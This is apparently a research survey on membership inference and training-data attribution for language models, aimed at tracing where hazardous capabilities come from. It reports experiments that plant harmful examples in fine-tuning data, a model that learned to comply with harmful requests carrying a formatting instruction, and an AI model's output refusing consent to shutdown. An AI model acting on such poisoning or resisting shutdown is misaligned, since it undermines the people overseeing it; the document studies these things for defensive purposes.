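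Splitting the data randomly rather than by date does not always solve the problem. Duan's team removed held-out texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, which made the remaining held-out texts slightly different from the training texts. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues found that word counts alone could distinguish the two groups with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of the resulting sets. This difference may explain an odd result in Yi and Li (2026), *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. On mathematics problems from a strictly filtered version of the same benchmark, an attack using only the model's loss reached an AUC of 0.946 with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.929 with one more than forty times as large. If memorization were responsible, the attack should have worked better on the larger model.

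Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia's training order. Because the developers had shuffled the data, texts just before and just after any point in training come from the same distribution. The team tested a copy of each model saved 95 percent of the way through its first pass over the data, treating earlier texts as members and later ones as non-members. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two sets apart, scoring between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks, including the loss, Min-K% and ReCaLL, scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than guessing. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a very small effect but would have detected one large enough to be useful.

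### Stronger attacks and newer scores

These attacks corrected for a text's predictability using little compute, if they corrected for it at all. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues used much more, pretraining many reference models for likelihood-ratio attacks. Wang and colleagues credit them with showing that such attacks can succeed even on pretraining data, but the AUC stayed below 0.7, according to Baidoo and Diboo. Hardly any auditor could afford to repeat the procedure for a commercial model.

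Other researchers have developed attacks for models that return only text. The attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* usually samples 50 continuations of a passage's first half and gives each one the score

coverage = (tokens of the real ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the real ending).

With GPT-4o, this score reached an AUC of 0.83 on an updated WikiMIA that again separates the texts by date. The AUC was 0.55 on a harder set the team built, which pairs pre-2017 versions of Wikipedia summaries with recent versions of the same summaries. This set is difficult for any attack because the two versions of a summary can share sentences. Still, most of the score's advantage over chance disappeared once the topics were the same.

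Yi and Li instead sample one word at a time and give partial credit for words with similar meanings. They built another date-based set to test recent commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat. Its members describe events from 2015 and 2016, while its non-members describe events from 2025, so a high score would be open to the same objection.

In September 2026, Ke, Liu and colleagues, in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, proposed a score that also considers how certain the model was. For each token they compute

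ℓ − λh,

where ℓ is the token's loss and h is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many words seem possible. A low loss is stronger evidence where the model had reason to be unsure. They set λ to 0.5 and average over the first occurrence of each token in the text. The average AUC across five models on WikiMIA was 0.696, compared with 0.679 for the best rival, and the true positive rate at 5 percent false positives was 22.0 percent.

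Banaei and colleagues tested a closely related score, which corresponds to λ = 1 averaged over all tokens, on properly matched documents. Its AUC was 0.566, the best of any score they tried that needed no reference model, but still of little practical use.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with texts from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It matched members and non-members on wording, and on date and quality where possible, and kept a non-member only if fewer than 20 percent of its 13-grams occurred in the corpus. The best AUC was 0.68, from the old zlib score. Choosing members at random instead changed individual AUCs by as much as 0.42, in either direction. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib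 by 0.31. An investigator with a mismatched comparison set therefore cannot correct an AUC by assuming that the mismatch inflated it.

Purpose-built collections of math problems were much easier to detect than other data. Attacks that worked reasonably well overall averaged 0.86 on them and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, the zlib score reached 0.99 with the largest OLMo 2 model. Exact repetition does not seem to be the reason, since web pages that occurred nine times were harder to detect than problems that occurred once or twice. However, a count of exact copies would miss reworded versions. Many tests for dangerous capabilities also consist of short questions in a fixed format, so they too may be easier to detect than ordinary web text, but none of these studies tested that.

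### A coin-flip experiment

Banaei and colleagues collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, and matched each pair on source, length and difficulty. They chose which document of each pair to insert into the training data by coin flip, so that membership depended only on chance. They then reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model with those documents in place. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced passages.

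The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and a search found no long overlap with the rest of the corpus. Seeing a document once raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.0221 relative to its partner's tokens, which makes each token about 2 percent more likely on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so the effect is real.

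It is too small and uneven to identify single documents reliably. Even with the Allen Institute's model as the reference, the attack detected only 3.8 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate. The table shows how the result depends on the reference. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs an investigator would need to detect training on a whole collection 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent false positive rate.

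| Reference for comparison | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | – |
| Released checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the standard data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Model trained on the standard data in the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the true positive rate to 8.8 percent. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped more. With separate thresholds and no noise adjustment, the attack identified 52 percent of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of arXiv papers. An outsider would need suitable documents of each type that were not in the training data to set these thresholds.

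Repetition makes detection much easier. For arXiv papers, the true positive rate rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. These rates are rough, because each of the repeated groups contained only about a hundred pairs. Later training weakened the traces. Documents seen early in the stage retained at most 21 percent of their peak effect at the end. Post-training erased less, leaving 89 percent of the average effect, though the AUC fell to about 0.70. A text can therefore have been in the corpus without these attacks detecting it.

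### Base rates

An investigator who gets a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the text was really in the corpus. That depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose 1 percent of the candidate texts are members, and an attack has a true positive rate of 10 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. Bayes' theorem gives

P(member | flagged) = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

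Of 100,000 texts, 1,000 were in the training corpus. The attack flags 100 of these members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Although it flags members at ten times the rate of non-members, only about 9 percent of the flagged texts were in the corpus.

The attack in this example is better than the one Banaei and colleagues measured, which had a true positive rate of 3.8 percent. At that rate, 0.8 percent of flagged texts would be members if 0.2 percent of candidates were members, 17 percent if 5 percent were, and 79 percent if half were. Membership inference is therefore poorly suited to screening a large collection of hazardous documents for the few that a model trained on. It is more informative about a text that the investigator already had good reason to suspect, but much of the confidence then comes from that reason.

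Because of such calculations, Baidoo and Diboo argued in November 2026 that researchers should report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1 percent or less, rather than rely on accuracy and AUC. Their paper reviews earlier studies and contains no new experiments, but the coin-flip results support the recommendation. The attack had a respectable-sounding AUC of 0.767 but missed 96 percent of members at the threshold that matters.

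### Can an attack prove training on a text?

The calculation above assumes that the investigator knows the false positive rate, which is the share of texts like this one that the attack would flag if the model had *not* trained on them. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this rate is usually unknown for a real model, and that ordinary membership inference therefore cannot prove that a model trained on a particular text. To measure the rate, the investigator needs comparable texts that the model has certainly never seen. Texts published after the model's release differ in date and topic, and texts from the same period may be in the training data. The alternative is a copy of the model trained without the text, which in practice only the developer could produce.

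Banaei and colleagues found how large the resulting error can be. Training on some arXiv papers also made the ones they had left out more likely, by 0.0421 per token. Being in the training data added only another 0.0232. An investigator who compared the two models without matched non-members would have mistaken the effect of training on similar papers for evidence of training on the paper in question.

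Researchers have proposed three ways around the problem. One is to plant random strings. Before publishing a document, its author picks one string at random from N equally likely ones and inserts it. Once a model is trained, the author ranks all N strings by their loss. If the model never trained on the document, the chosen string is equally likely to land at any rank, so the probability that it lands among the top k is exactly k/N. Coming first out of 1,000 has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and no comparison with human writing is necessary. Baidoo and Diboo describe a related measure called exposure,

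exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank,

which is 10 for a string that comes first out of 1,024.

The author has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, so this method cannot help with hazardous text that is already online. The developer's filters may also remove strings that look like gibberish, and a string that appears only once in training may leave too little trace to detect. The coin-flip experiment included artificial texts, some of them random tokens, and their scores varied erratically between training runs. The AUC for the whole artificial group was only 0.645, although its average gain in likelihood was more than twice that of the real documents.

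Another approach, called dataset inference, tests a collection of texts instead of a single one. Averaging over a group reduces the effect of random variation between documents, so in the coin-flip experiment the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty. But averaging does not remove systematic differences between the groups being compared. When the team compared 13 arXiv papers with Stack Exchange posts, all absent from the model's training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

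This approach suits benchmarks because their creators can make the comparison set themselves. If they publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest secret, the secret half is a fair sample of text the model did not train on. Yonatan Oren and colleagues devised a test that does not need a secret half. If a benchmark's questions have no natural order, a model should not assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one unless it trained on the published file.

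The remaining approach is to extract the text from the model. If a model continues a long and unpredictable passage word for word, it is unlikely to have done so by chance. Even if each of 50 tokens had a one in two chance of being right, the model would get them all right only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Zhang's team accepts extraction as a possible way to prove, with a controlled false positive rate, that a text was in the training data.

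Extracting a passage from a model does not quite establish that the exact passage was in the corpus, because near-duplicates were enough for extraction in the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues. This matters little for tracing a capability, since a near-duplicate of a hazardous answer also contains the answer. The greater limitation is that models can recite only a small part of their training data, so a failed extraction is almost no evidence that a text was absent.

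### What a positive result says about a dangerous capability

If a model answers a hazardous question correctly and an attack flags a web page that contains the answer, this shows at best that the page was in the corpus, not that the test score would have been different without it. In the coin-flip experiment, a single exposure made a document's own words about 2 percent more likely, which is far less than the model would need to recall the document's contents.

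The flag may not even be evidence of copying rather than generalization. A model trained on many related papers will predict an unseen paper on the same subject more easily, as happened with the arXiv papers. That broad training could also let it answer the question by generalizing. Without matched non-members from the same specialty for comparison, the investigator would expect a positive result under either explanation.

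Extraction is more informative because it shows that the model can produce the answer from memory when prompted with the surrounding text. If a model can recite a hazardous solution, evaluators have good reason to discount its success on that item, although it may also be able to solve the problem without reciting the solution.

A negative result is weak evidence that the model did not copy, because the attacks miss most members and depend on exact wording. Even a change of file format weakens the signal. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on the LaTeX source of papers and measured the signal on text extracted from the PDF versions, only about 35 percent of it remained. Ke and colleagues' AUC on WikiMIA fell only from 0.696 to 0.688 when they paraphrased the texts, which seems to show the opposite. But an attack that detects dates would still work after paraphrasing, since a paraphrased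 article from 2023 still describes events from 2023. If a model learned a hazardous answer from a semantic duplicate, an investigator who tests the original wording will probably find nothing.

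## Estimating which training examples shaped a model's output

Corpus search and membership inference do not show whether a text changed the model's answers. Retraining without the text would show this, but doing so for every candidate is too expensive. Training data attribution methods instead score how much each training example contributed to an output. Many of them build on the influence function, a formula that uses the finished model's gradients to estimate the result of retraining. A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases.

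### Deriving the formula

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model with parameters θ, training examples z₁ to z_N and a loss L:

1. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).
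2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move to θ(ε), which minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ).
3. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
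5. Choose an output f(θ), such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of f times the rate at which the parameters move.

The influence of z on f is therefore

−∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*),

or minus the output's gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient of the example's loss. A positive value means that extra weight on z would raise f. Each example already has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. Multiplying the influence by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removal.

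### A case small enough to check

Suppose the "model" is a single number θ, and training fits it to the data 1, 2 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best fit is the mean, 4, where the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5 and the Hessian is 1. With θ itself as the output, the influence of the 9 is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the mean by 5 × (−1/3) = −1.67. The actual shift is −2.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

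The prediction is too small because the formula keeps the curvature fixed. Each of the three points contributes equally to the curvature, so removing the 9 leaves only two-thirds of it. With N points, the predicted shift is (N − 1)/N of the true one, so the error would be negligible for a thousand points. A language model trains on far more examples than that, but only a handful may contain a given rare fact, and then the error could be large again.

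A second 9 in the data creates a different problem:

| Data | Removed | Predicted shift of the mean | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 | the 9 | −1.67 | −2.50 |
| 1, 2, 9, 9 | one 9 | −0.94 | −1.25 |
| 1, 2, 9, 9 | both 9s | −1.88 | −3.75 |

Removing one 9 changes the mean by only a third as much as removing both, because the other 9 still pulls the mean up. Adding the true effects of removing each one separately gives −2.50, which still understates the joint effect. Approximating single removals more accurately would not help, because even their exact effects don't add up to the joint effect.

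Near-duplicates cause the same trouble in language models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed this by retraining. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 originals and four copies of each, with one token of the answer replaced in each copy.

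Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average. For a record with near-duplicates, the loss fell by only 0.50, because a model that had missed one version had usually seen others. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers much better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the generated and the true answer averaged 0.36 for records with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique ones. Judging memorization by each record's effect on itself would therefore have wrongly ranked the unique records as more memorized.

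Comparing the influence of all the training examples on a record reveals its near-duplicates. The most influential example had on average 9.1 times the influence of the next one when the record was unique, but 1.3 times when it had near-duplicates. An investigator who finds several examples with similarly high scores for a hazardous answer should therefore treat them as a group.

### Approximations for large models

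The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The team used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes two main simplifications. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. It then builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

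For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries. The "eigenvalue correction" then measures the curvature along each of the main directions these matrices define, instead of assuming it is a simple product. The method also adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, because dividing by a curvature near zero would give enormous scores.

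Computing the gradients of every training example in a corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues reduced the compute per question by calculating each training gradient once and comparing it with many questions at once. Other methods, including LoGRA, TrackStar and LESS, use gradient projection, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix to produce a much shorter vector. The matrix is chosen so that dot products between the short vectors stay close to those between the full gradients. An investigator can store the short vectors and reuse them for later questions.

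A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes there is a single best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Large neural networks have many equally good solutions, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score as an estimate of the result of a different procedure, which starts from the finished model, changes the weight of one example and lets the parameters adjust, with a penalty for moving far from the original parameters or changing the predictions on other data. EK-FAC's scores matched the results of this procedure about as closely as the scores from a much slower, older method, and more closely than plain dot products of gradients.

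The team did not compare the scores with full retraining. They expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganizes the model's internal workings. Such cases matter particularly for capabilities. For example, an early batch of textbooks might help a model form a general problem-solving mechanism, which it later uses to learn from everything else. If a small adjustment to the finished model left that mechanism intact, the textbooks would get low scores.

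### First results on large language models

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four Anthropic research models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had applied it to models with at most 300 million. Grosse's team scanned at least 10 million sequences of pretraining text for most of the outputs they studied.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the output, but single sequences mattered little. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. In the eight cases the team plotted, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. The researchers concluded that many examples together had produced these outputs. Meeus and colleagues' results suggest some caution, because if a text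 exists in hundreds of versions, its influence would also be spread thinly across them, even if the model were reciting it.

The most influential texts were more abstractly related to the output in larger models. For one output, an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, the smallest model's top sequences only shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". The largest model's top sequence was a science fiction passage in which a crew must leave behind a ship's computer, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the research, describes the same change for a math word problem. The smaller model's top text shared only the word "clip" with the problem, while the larger model's explained how to solve a similar one.

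Surprisingly, even in the larger models, a training text had almost no influence unless it mentioned things in the same order as the prompt and answer. For a question about the first president of the United States, a text would have to mention the office before it named George Washington.

These results cover only pretraining, even though many of the outputs came from a fine-tuned assistant. The team also left out the models' attention layers, which move information between tokens, and searched only a fraction of the corpus.

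### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare factual recall with reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the models' answers. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple linear equations.

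They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer twice with the smaller model, each time with the steps spread over separate documents, and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample does not fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained the result of a step but were not among the 500 most influential.

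The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. The team found code or formulas for calculating a slope among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others that used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming material, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance.

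For dangerous capabilities, this suggests that deleting the pages that contain the answer could help when the question is one of fact, but may not when the model solves the problem with a general procedure. But the tasks were elementary, and the sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. It would be more plausible for an unusual technique that only a few documents describe.

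The study also provides evidence against treating concentrated influence as a sign of recall. In the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This difference could be noise. The researchers also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents.

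Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores in a separate fine-tuning experiment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random. They did not repeat this test with the pretraining documents. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changed the training data itself and found that models trained first on abstract, structured data then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. The abstract data did not consist of ordinary documents that explain procedures, so the experiment gives some support to the general idea but not to the rankings.

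### Comparing scores with retraining

The most direct test of an attribution method is whether it predicts what happens when researchers change the training data. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers choose random subsets S₁, …, S_K of the training data and determine the output f(Sₖ) of a model trained on each. If τᵢ is the method's score for example i, its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is

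the correlation, over all K subsets, between f(Sₖ) and Σ τᵢ for i in Sₖ.

It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if its scores are useless. Researchers usually average it over many outputs.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, computed it for pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets and 500 test texts at each size. They also introduced a new method that avoids the gradients of individual examples:

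1. It assigns the training examples at random to many overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the model's predictions that imitates the effect of training on that subset. The correction uses the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce as it reads a text.
3. It applies each correction to the output under investigation and records the change in loss.
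4. It looks for a set of example scores, most of them zero, that would account for all these changes.

The last step works because each example belongs to a different combination of subsets. If the loss changes a lot for every subset that contains a particular example, and little for the others, that example probably gets a high score.

The correlations were low for every method. On the largest model, STRIDE scored 0.167 and LoGRA 0.114. An embedding model, which does not use the language model, scored 0.128, and simple word matching scored 0.089. A correlation of 0.167 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation between subsets. Some of the rest is probably noise between training runs, but an investigator could not rely on these methods for individual documents. The best methods did better on small fine-tuning datasets, reaching 0.46 on one.

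The measure also almost never covers the case that matters to a developer who wants to filter a topic, which is the removal of every related text at once. If each subset is a random half of the data, the chance that it leaves out all ten copies of a text is 1 in 1,024. Adding up individual scores doesn't solve this, because it assumes that effects are additive, and that assumption failed badly for the two 9s.

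### Finding examples that researchers planted

Retraining on hundreds of subsets takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a simpler test. They mix a known set of examples into the training data and check whether a method ranks them highly.

In one such test, described in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and various numbers of harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly caused the harmful behavior, since a Llama 2 model trained only on harmless examples complied with 0.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent after training on a mixture. The team then checked how often the highest-scoring training example for a harmful response was harmful.

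Three gradient-based methods were right at least 92 percent of the time on Llama 2 when half the examples were harmful, but only 0.1 to 7.3 percent of the time when about 8 percent were harmful. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, was right 97.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the gradient-based methods' poor results to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and a weakness in the definition of influence, since a large change in parameters need not change behavior much. They did not test EK-FAC, so their results do not directly contradict those of Grosse and colleagues.

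*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) included EK-FAC in a broader comparison of methods. One task was to find a small set of unsafe examples, fewer than 100, among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, the conversations included safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble unsafe examples in topic and style. Another task was to trace facts to the training texts that supported them. To prevent methods from succeeding by matching words, the researchers changed names in those texts, for instance replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a false fact.

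The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The two middle columns show average precision, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score below 0.01. The last column shows the share of supporting texts among the 50 highest-ranked.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Supporting texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (BM25) | – | – | 0.236 |
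| Similarity of representations | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

No method was best at everything. The attribution methods often mistook refusals for unsafe examples, but a classifier that used only the text rarely did. When tracing facts, the gradient-based methods clearly beat word matching, but they did not always beat methods that compare representations. EK-FAC found more of the supporting texts than word matching did, but fewer than LESS or the two similarity methods. It was the best at ranking a supporting text near the very top.

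Success at finding planted examples can be misleading, because a method may recognize the text without detecting any effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues showed this using a small model fine-tuned on web text that they had deliberately contaminated with copies of problems from a mathematics benchmark. The model then solved 82 to 90 percent of the copied problems, depending on the run, while its accuracy on other problems stayed about the same.

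For each copied problem, the team checked whether a method gave the training copy an extreme score. LoGRA did so for 62.1 percent of the problems, and LoGRA combined with STRIDE for 74.2 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance. The combination counts a hit by either method, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more texts. AirRep, which compares texts using a separately trained encoder, found even more of the copies. But it found 94 percent of the copies of problems the model had *not* memorized and 90 percent of the copies of problems it had memorized. AirRep had detected identical wording, and its scores did not show which copies had affected the model.

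The strong results for similarity methods are harder to interpret because, in Li and colleagues' experiment, the influential examples were also the ones that most resembled the output. A method could therefore succeed by detecting resemblance alone. An investigator of a dangerous capability needs a method that also works when the most similar examples are not the influential ones, such as when a model has seen a hazardous answer in training but solves the problem by other means.

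Gradient-based methods do not always beat a keyword search, even when methods are judged by how much the texts they find affect the model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it generate sentences. For every sentence, they took one training step on the text each method ranked highest and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. The change averaged 159 percent for texts found by BM25, a keyword search. It averaged 4 percent for texts found by a version of TrackStar, a gradient-based method, and 1.6 percent for random texts.

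The team's own method works backward from the generated sentence. It briefly trains one copy of the model toward the sentence and another away from it, then finds the training texts on which the two copies differ most. It scored 134 percent for the top text but beat the keyword search when the researchers used three or more texts. Its advantage was larger on a second model trained on literary works, where the aim was to trace style. For four passages from that model, the researchers removed between 20 and 100 of the top texts and retrained from scratch. The loss on the passages rose most when they removed the texts their own method had chosen. Few studies include such a check, but this one covers only four passages and a model trained on 2 million tokens.

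### Harmful text in a pretraining corpus

For safety work, the practical question is whether removing the highest-scoring data changes the model. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on a large set of toxic outputs, and retrained the model without the top-scoring documents.

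Removing up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but also lowered accuracy on a language test by 13 percent. The standard formula had evidently failed to find the documents responsible. The researchers say this happened because many high-scoring documents were full of ordinary words and punctuation that would help predict almost any text, and because one toxic sentence can go undetected when a long document gets a single score.

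In response, the researchers subtracted each text's influence on *non-toxic* outputs, which cancels the contribution of ordinary language, and scored individual tokens instead of whole documents. They selected about 2 percent of all tokens and trained new models with a penalty for predicting them. Toxicity fell by a factor of up to ten, but the new scores can't be credited with the whole reduction because the training method changed too. The researchers found that deleting the tokens was not enough. Deletion only stops a model from learning from them, whereas the penalty trains it to avoid them.

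They also reduced the computation needed by scoring data with a smaller model than the one they wanted to change. Scoring a billion tokens on one advanced chip took 145 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, but 7.5 hours with the 160-million-parameter model and some other savings. The small model's scores still worked for models up to 7.5 times its size. This probably wouldn't hold for capabilities, because Grosse and colleagues found that training examples influence small models through shared words and large models through shared ideas. Scoring with a small model might therefore miss the documents that teach a large model a procedure.

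### Tracing a behavior instead of one output

Coalson and colleagues averaged over many toxic outputs because a single output contains much that has nothing to do with toxicity. Another solution is to trace a concept inside the model. A model's activations at a given layer form a vector, and researchers can often find a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output f in the influence formula with

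v · a(x),

where a(x) is the model's activation vector for a text x and v is the direction for the trait. The formula then estimates how much each training example strengthens the trait, whatever words the model uses to express it.

The full calculation is as slow as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that leaving out the Hessian and making some further simplifications leads to a much cheaper score,

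v · [a(training answer) − a(the model's own answer)],

which is high when the training answer expresses the trait more strongly than what the model would have written anyway. The cheapest version keeps only the first term. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the score above 142 seconds and the cheapest version 57.

The team tested these scores on datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its responses were. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models tested, the full method worked best on all four datasets. The versions that need less computation often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

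The most realistic test so far is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri investigated a fault that nobody had planted. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had begun to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. It learned to do this during a stage of post-training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

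The researchers collected 150 prompts that the model refused before this stage and answered after it. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response, then averaged the differences into one vector, the probe. They computed a similar difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

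To test the ranking, the researchers retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, and harmful responses to 120 test prompts fell by 63 percent. Switching the "accepted" and "rejected" labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78 percent, although the model's score on math problems dropped slightly. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84 percent.

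Once the team had built the probe, ranking all the data cost about $30. A version of LESS cost $320, and a language model that rated toxicity cost $500. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by either of these methods led to a smaller reduction than removing the same number chosen by the probe. Both methods did better than the probe in the smallest removal the team tried, so the probe was not better at picking out the few worst pairs.

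### From tendencies to capabilities

Toxicity, "evil" responses and compliance with harmful requests are tendencies rather than capabilities. OLMo 2 could presumably write a false message about a competitor before the stage that Goodfire studied, since it could already write all kinds of messages. Training on the preference data made it more likely to comply when asked for one, and removing some of that data largely restored its refusals. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model lost any knowledge or skill. An investigator who traced a model's answers to hazardous questions in the same way might find the data that made it comply rather than the data from which it learned the answers.

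Parts of the approach should still work for capabilities. An investigator can score the influence of training data on many correct answers at once and subtract its influence on ordinary questions from the same field. This should cancel the effect of shared vocabulary and exam format, much as Coalson and colleagues canceled the effect of ordinary language. The investigator still needs to test the scores by removing the top-ranked data and retraining. The result must also be compared with removing the same amount of data chosen at random or by keyword search, because removing enough text on any subject will lower the model's test score on it.

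Goodfire and Kowal et al. traced traits that appear throughout a response, such as its tone or willingness to help. None of these experiments tested whether a single direction in a model's activations could represent a capability, which is less clear. Skill at finding software flaws may consist of many separate pieces of knowledge, and a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers might mostly reflect the topic or the model's confidence.

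Pretraining also involves far more data than post-training. A developer can rank a few hundred thousand post-training examples for tens of dollars, then retrain in hours or days. But most knowledge comes from pretraining, and scoring the whole pretraining corpus costs far too much, so an investigator would have to start from a short list of examples found by searching the corpus.

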